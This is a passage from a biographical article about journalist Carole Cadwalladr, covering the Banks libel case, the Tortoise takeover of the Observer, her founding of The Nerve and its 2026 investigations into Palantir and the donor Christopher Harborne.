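Cadwalladr had repeatedly alleged a connection between Cambridge Analytica and the Leave campaigns, and the Observer's news story in March 2018 said the firm had worked with "the winning Brexit campaign". Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2020) nonetheless defended the reporting by arguing that informed people had never alleged a connection. The Observer had a better case on Russia when it objected, in a passage quoted by Boing Boing's *UK ICO report on Cambridge Analytica finds no illegal activity* (2020), to people treating the letter as a full investigation of Russian influence. Denham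 had found no additional evidence on the firm's servers, but had passed earlier leads to the National Crime Agency because they were outside her remit.

### The TED talk and Arron Banks

Cadwalladr had become a techno-utopian through TED in 2005. On 15 April 2019 she addressed the "gods of Silicon Valley" in a talk at TED's Vancouver conference, which Facebook and Google sponsored. She accused Facebook of "spreading lies in darkness paid for with illegal cash" and doubted that Britain could hold a free and fair election again.

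She also mentioned "the lies that Arron Banks has told" about a covert relationship with the Russian government, and repeated the accusation in a tweet that June. Banks sued her personally for libel. In December 2019 a judge ruled that her words meant he had lied about a secret relationship with Russia concerning illegal campaign funding. She said she had not intended that meaning, dropped her defence of truth and apologised.

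In the High Court's *Arron Banks -v- Carole Cadwalladr* (2022), Mrs Justice Steyn dismissed the claim in June 2022. She accepted that Cadwalladr had reasonably believed the talk to be in the public interest, but only until 29 April 2020, when the Electoral Commission accepted that there was no evidence of a crime. She found no serious harm after that date. In the Court of Appeal's *Banks v Cadwalladr* (2023), three judges disagreed with that finding for the talk but not for the tweet. Banks received £35,000 in damages. Cadwalladr also had to pay 60 per cent of his costs and all of her own, more than £1 million altogether.

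Cadwalladr had called the case a SLAPP, a lawsuit meant to silence a critic. According to Inforrm (2022), Steyn thought the label "neither fair nor apt" because Cadwalladr had no defence of truth and her public interest defence had only partly succeeded.

Supporters had given nearly £1.1 million towards her costs by May 2023. She told Ponsford (2023), in *Cadwalladr seeks Supreme Court ruling over ‘chilling’ Arron Banks £1m costs order*, that Guardian News and Media should have defended the case because it had seen the talk in advance and the disputed sentence came from her Observer reporting. She failed to get permission to appeal to the Supreme Court. In November 2023 her lawyers announced an application to the European Court of Human Rights, but Press Gazette had reported no ruling by June 2026.

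## Leaving the Observer and founding The Nerve, 2024 to 2026

In autumn 2024, while Cadwalladr was still waiting for an outcome in Strasbourg, news broke that Tortoise Media wanted to buy the Observer. Tortoise, a small company founded in 2019 and best known for podcasts, had never made a profit. James Harding, a former editor of The Times and director of BBC News, led it. The seller, Guardian Media Group, belonged to the Scott Trust, which exists to protect the Guardian's journalism and had investments worth well over £1 billion.

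### The sale

Anna Bateson, the group's chief executive, told staff that the trust had not been looking for a buyer. Michigan Public's *Nearly 500 journalists walk out at 'The Guardian' and its sister paper* (2024) quotes her account that Tortoise approached the trust when managers were already worried about a print newspaper that came out once a week and only in Britain, and expected it to be losing money within a few years. *Tortoise-Observer deal signed and Lucy Rock named print editor* (Tobitt, 2024) reports that The Observer contributed £3 million to the group in the year to August 2024, but the group said the paper already made a loss once it paid its share of common costs. Six former editors of the paper wrote to the trust that they saw "no crisis that could possibly justify a rushed sale".

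Harding and Cadwalladr both appeared on Prospect's *The Observer’s existential crisis* (2024), a podcast episode released on 7 November. Guardian managers then wrote to her for the third time, telling her to "desist" from her public statements. They accused her of disparaging the company and her colleagues and of getting facts wrong. She denied disparaging anyone and told Ponsford that nobody had explained which facts were wrong (*Observer writer speaks out over ‘grave threat’ to title at press freedom conference*, 2024). Being freelance had made it easier for her to argue with her critics online, but the company's freelance contract forbade her to bring it into disrepute.

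On 22 November, Cadwalladr gave the main speech at a press freedom conference in Malta and called the Guardian's management "an active threat to press freedom". She said she was speaking for the journalists of both papers, 93 per cent of whom had just voted to strike. The vote showed that they opposed the sale, though many might not have put it as she did. A source close to the Guardian called her a fantastic campaigning journalist but said the deal would help the Observer thrive.

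Nearly 500 journalists began a first 48-hour strike on 4 December, the anniversary of the Observer's first issue. They wanted the trust to pause the sale and consider other bidders. ABC News' *Sale of UK's Observer, world's oldest Sunday newspaper* reported that the trust instead approved the sale that Friday, the day after the strike ended. The two companies agreed the deal on 10 December, during the second strike, and signed it on 18 December.

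Tortoise paid in cash and shares and promised to invest £25 million over five years. The Scott Trust supplied £5 million of that investment in return for 9 per cent of the enlarged company, valuing the whole business at £55 million. The media analyst Alex DeGroote told Tobitt he valued Tortoise at about £6 million and the Observer at about £16 million. His estimates support Cadwalladr's view that the trust had made a poor bargain, although the Guardian also expected to earn back more than its £5 million by selling printing, distribution and marketing services to Tortoise.

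The Guardian published its last Observer on 20 April 2025, and Tortoise published its first a week later. Ponsford and Maher report in *Rachel Sylvester named Observer political editor as around half staff leave title* that around half of the 70 staff took redundancy and about six more found jobs at the Guardian. *What happens when five seasoned journalists embrace the creator economy*, an article on the trade site Journalism.co.uk, says around 60 per cent chose redundancy. The higher figure may include the people who moved to the Guardian, since 35 and six make 41, or 59 per cent of 70. The New Review, whose editors had worked with Cadwalladr for years, was among the departments that lost the most staff.

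### Two letters in one day

Cadwalladr did not get to choose whether to stay. The New World's *Campaigner Carole out of the the door at the Observer* had reported that she was leaving within days of the takeover being confirmed, but in January 2025 the Guardian reached an agreement with the National Union of Journalists (NUJ) that should have kept her at the paper. Under it, freelances on contracts were to get new ones from Tortoise, running until March 2026. *Guardian management agrees deal with staff over Observer sale dispute* (Ponsford, 2025) gave Cadwalladr as an example of the writers who would benefit.

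A month later the Guardian told her that her contract would end with its last edition of the Observer. On the same day, Tortoise wrote that it would not offer her one. "I managed to get sacked twice in one day," she told a union meeting in March, according to London Freelance Branch's *Tortoise trouble*. About 20 contract freelances were due to transfer, and an Observer insider said that she was the only contracted writer Tortoise had turned down. This is consistent with later reporting by Brooker (2025), who confirmed that September in *Observer cuts casual shifts amidst drop in pages for Sunday title* that contract freelances had received their year-long guarantees.

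Laura Davison, the NUJ's general secretary, said Tortoise's decision appeared to breach the January agreement, and that it would be a serious concern if Cadwalladr's legitimate criticism of the sale had influenced it. The Guardian said the matter was one for Tortoise. Tortoise would not comment on the alleged breach, but *Carole Cadwalladr dropped by Tortoise ahead of Observer takeover* (Ponsford, 2025) reports its reason for dropping her. Tortoise said it wanted "two newsrooms where people have shared values and confidence in each other", and that Cadwalladr had made clear she did not think it was right for the Observer. It also said it admired her journalism and invited her to a meeting. This explanation comes close to confirming the union's fear, because Tortoise complained only about her opinion of the company and not about her work.

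Cadwalladr could not have taken redundancy, as some accounts say she did, because the Guardian had told its contract freelances that they did not qualify. *Former Observer big-hitters launch new title with redundancy payouts* (Tobitt, 2025) reports that the four other founders of The Nerve funded their time with redundancy money, while Cadwalladr used the income from her newsletter. The mistake probably spread through shorter versions of the story. *Newsbrand launched by ex-Observer staff expands team six months on* (Tobitt, 2026) says that all five used redundancy payments. According to Press Gazette, these could be as much as £120,000 plus notice for staff.

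At the union meeting Cadwalladr described herself as "essentially a fake freelance", because all her income had come from one organisation for 20 years. She had never joined the freelance branch, and the agreement that protected Guardian staff did not cover her. She also questioned Tortoise's hope of attracting 170,000 paying subscribers within three years to a website that did not yet exist, when the Daily Mail, with its enormous existing audience, had only just reached 100,000. She objected that Harding would be both proprietor and editor, with nobody to keep the business side away from the journalism. She had a point, since Harding was a major shareholder as well as editor-in-chief, but Tortoise had also set up an independent editorial board with a seat for the Scott Trust.

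In Malta she had called the sale the beginning of the end of the newspaper. Brooker reported that, five months after the transfer, the paper had fewer pages and its Saturday freelance production shifts had fallen from twelve to three. Newspapers often get thinner in August, however, and the Observer was still publishing.

### The newsletter, the podcasts and a second TED talk

Cadwalladr began preparing for life outside the Observer before she lost her contract. In November 2024, just after Donald Trump's re-election, she wrote "How to Survive the Broligarchy", a column of 20 numbered pieces of advice. Broligarchy is her word for the political power of technology billionaires. She says she coined it in July 2024, but her literary agency, Susanna Lea Associates, gives the date as June on its page for a 180-page book with the same title as the column. The advice ranged from the practical (pay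 in cash, download the encrypted messaging app Signal) to the rude. She credited the historian Timothy Snyder's *On Tyranny* as her model.

That month she also launched a newsletter on Substack. In February 2025, the week the two letters arrived, she renamed it after the column and added a podcast. By then it had about 55,000 subscribers, more than 1,000 of them paying. In it she wrote about Trump and Silicon Valley, and raised questions about Tortoise's funding and Harding's business connections. In *How to Survive the Broligarchy* (2025), she said she wanted to try "live" journalism, in which readers could watch an investigation develop and contribute to it. She had already done some similar work with The Citizens, a non-profit she founded in 2020 that brings together journalists, film-makers, data scientists and lawyers to campaign against the unchecked power of technology companies and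 governments.

She made two investigative podcast series that winter. *Sergei & the Westminster Spy Ring*, made with the journalist Peter Jukes, was about Russian interference in Britain and reached number one in Apple's podcast chart in December. She made *Stalked* for the BBC with her former stepdaughter, Hannah Mossman Moore, about the search for Mossman Moore's online stalker. The police had given a suspect a harassment notice and let him go. The pair kept investigating while the series aired, and in February they named the man they believed was responsible. *Stalked* was then the most popular true-crime podcast in the country, according to Ponsford.

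In April 2025 she went back to TED, six years after the talk that had led Arron Banks to sue her. This time she consulted a libel lawyer first. She told an audience full of technology executives that they were watching a coup. She argued that Silicon Valley's leaders had made the same bargain with Trump that Russia's oligarchs made with Vladimir Putin, who let them get rich as long as they were loyal. The bargain might not protect them, since Mikhail Khodorkovsky, one of those oligarchs, spent ten years in prison after Putin tired of him.

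Much of the talk was about data. She said that the first thing Elon Musk did in government was to send his staff into the US Treasury to get it, and she urged people to behave as if "Instagram is the Stasi", the East German secret police. She had just explained that the companies collect data to sell things, which was never the Stasi's purpose, but she argued that a government could use the same data. She then showed the audience a TED talk that ChatGPT had written in her style. She called it "creepily plausible" and, a moment later, said that AI was as dumb as a rock, which is hard to reconcile with the first remark. Her main complaint was that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on her work without her consent. The Guardian had since signed a deal with the company. In 2019 she had addressed the gods of Silicon Valley, but she now took the word back and told them, "You are men, and you are careless."

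Cadwalladr wanted her last article for the Observer to be about her second TED talk. Her editors had put her account of the first on the front page. In *Speaking truth to tech gods* (2025), she wrote that the paper had turned the new article down and would not let her write about TED "in any form". The editors seem to have changed their minds. On 20 April, the final Guardian-owned edition included an article by her arguing that people still had time to stop Trump and his Silicon Valley allies from running their lives, if they acted quickly. Eight days later, PR Smith's *How we can stop broligarchs controlling us* (2025) recommended it as her final piece for the paper, along with both TED talks.

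### Five founders and a newsletter

While the Guardian was negotiating with Tortoise, several of Cadwalladr's colleagues looked for a way for the journalists to take over the Observer. They didn't find one, but the search made them think about what they could afford to start from nothing. Sarah Donaldson told Meg Carter, in *Plugging the progressive gap*, that new titles could no longer rely on Google and social media to bring in readers. They would have to start small and cheaply, with writers people already wanted to read.

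Donaldson, who had edited Cadwalladr throughout the Cambridge Analytica investigation, became editor-in-chief of The Nerve. Jane Ferguson, the former editor of the New Review, is executive editor, Imogen Carter is head of culture and Lynsey Irvine is creative director, her former job at the Observer. Cadwalladr is the investigative journalist, and signed *It's the Nerve's first weekend edition* (2025) as "co-founder and editor at large". The Nerve's *A new independent media title covering culture, politics and tech* promises that the journalists will own the title and that there will be no paywall. Readers can support it with £6.95 a month, £68 a year or £250 a year as founding members, and get perks such as priority booking for events. The Guardian raises money from its readers in much the same way.

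The founders announced The Nerve on 26 September 2025 and sent out the first newsletter four days later. They published through Beehiiv, a Substack rival that also offered them legal support. This was useful because the first edition included Cadwalladr's investigation into the funding of the Tony Blair Institute, the former prime minister's policy organisation. She had been researching the influence of Larry Ellison, the co-founder of the software company Oracle, and wrote in *The Nerve*, a post on her own newsletter, that she kept finding links to Israel, as she had with Russia in 2016. Her remarks about Russia had led to a libel case. The night before publication, Trump announced that Blair would join his "peace board" for Gaza, so the team had to edit the article again and repeat the legal checks. In November, Prospect's *The Nerve* (2025) asked how the founders would cope if her latest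 story got them into legal trouble.

The other contents included cultural recommendations from Nicole Kidman and a column by the comedian Stewart Lee, who had been one of the Observer's most popular writers. The founders had hoped for 1,000 paying members by the end of October. *New launch from ex-Observer staff nears 1,000 paying subscribers in a week* (Tobitt, 2025) reported more than 900 by 2 October and 1,150 by 6 October, when another 10,000 people had signed up for free. After three months, 12 per cent of subscribers were paying. By May 2026 The Nerve had a total of 30,000 subscribers.

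The Nerve has not said how many of the 30,000 pay. If the proportion was still 12 per cent, it had about 3,600 members, who would have brought in between £245,000 and £300,000 a year at the ordinary prices. That would not be much to pay five founders, their contributors and any new staff. Membership was the main source of income, but The Nerve also carried some of Beehiiv's advertisements and had received grants for its investigations. Donaldson was wary of depending on grants. She told Meg Carter that journalism would become "a charitable kind of profession" if nobody could make it pay.

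In May 2026 The Nerve nevertheless took on four more journalists. The novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow and the former radio presenter Sangita Myska became columnists. Alice McCool, who had been investigating for the campaign group Good Law Project, and Lucia Osborne-Crowley, a court reporter who had written a book about Ghislaine Maxwell's trial, joined as investigative reporters. Cadwalladr said the two reporters would build on The Nerve's ongoing investigations.

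### Palantir and the Harborne Receipts

Two subjects dominated The Nerve's investigations in 2026, and both continued work that Cadwalladr had begun a decade earlier. The first was Palantir, an American company co-founded by the investor Peter Thiel that supplies governments with data-analysis software. In April, Cadwalladr, Charlie Young and Ian Tucker reported that Palantir had hired more than 30 senior British officials, dozens of them from the departments that awarded its £670 million of contracts. Transparency experts told them that this created an "acute" risk of corruption, though the hiring is not evidence that anyone behaved corruptly.

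In October, Max Colbert put the contracts at £992 million or more. This was £322 million above the April figure, but his total drew on newly surfaced disclosures, so the increase may not all come from contracts signed since then. A few days earlier, Cadwalladr had reported on a letter to the Labour MP Clive Lewis from Tom Watson, a former Labour colleague who had just joined Palantir. According to The Nerve, Watson warned Lewis over his criticism of Palantir and said Lewis had "made the case against the company more or less continuously".

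The second subject was money in British politics. The Nerve ran a series called the Harborne Receipts about Christopher Harborne, a cryptocurrency billionaire who lives in Thailand, and Cadwalladr wrote or co-wrote its main instalments. According to The Nerve, Harborne is the biggest funder of Nigel Farage, who now leads the party Reform UK. Rusbridger (2026), in *Nigel Farage pocketing £5m from a donor shows he’s unfit for power*, reports that Harborne also gave Farage £5 million personally and complains that most of the British press barely noticed.

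In June she and Osborne-Crowley revisited Farage's decision to withdraw about 300 Brexit Party candidates before the 2019 general election, which helped Boris Johnson's Conservatives. Their headline suggested three possible reasons: crypto, peerages or political self-sacrifice. In July she and Young described how Harborne had become a favoured backer of the Conservative government soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and then a major shareholder in QinetiQ, a formerly state-owned defence laboratory. As with Robert Mercer in 2017, it is much easier to establish what Harborne gave and whom he met than what he received in return.

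Cadwalladr put the findings into a single timeline in August. In her introduction, she argued that Farage was a symptom, not the cause, of forces changing politics worldwide. Nine years earlier, she had credited Mercer with helping to bring about Brexit.

Besides her investigations for The Nerve, Cadwalladr interviewed Stephen Sackur, the former presenter of the BBC's HardTalk, in October 2026 about his book on courageous reporters. A month earlier the site had published an essay by Virginia Heffernan on how Steven Pinker, who had first invited Cadwalladr to TED, "lost his way".
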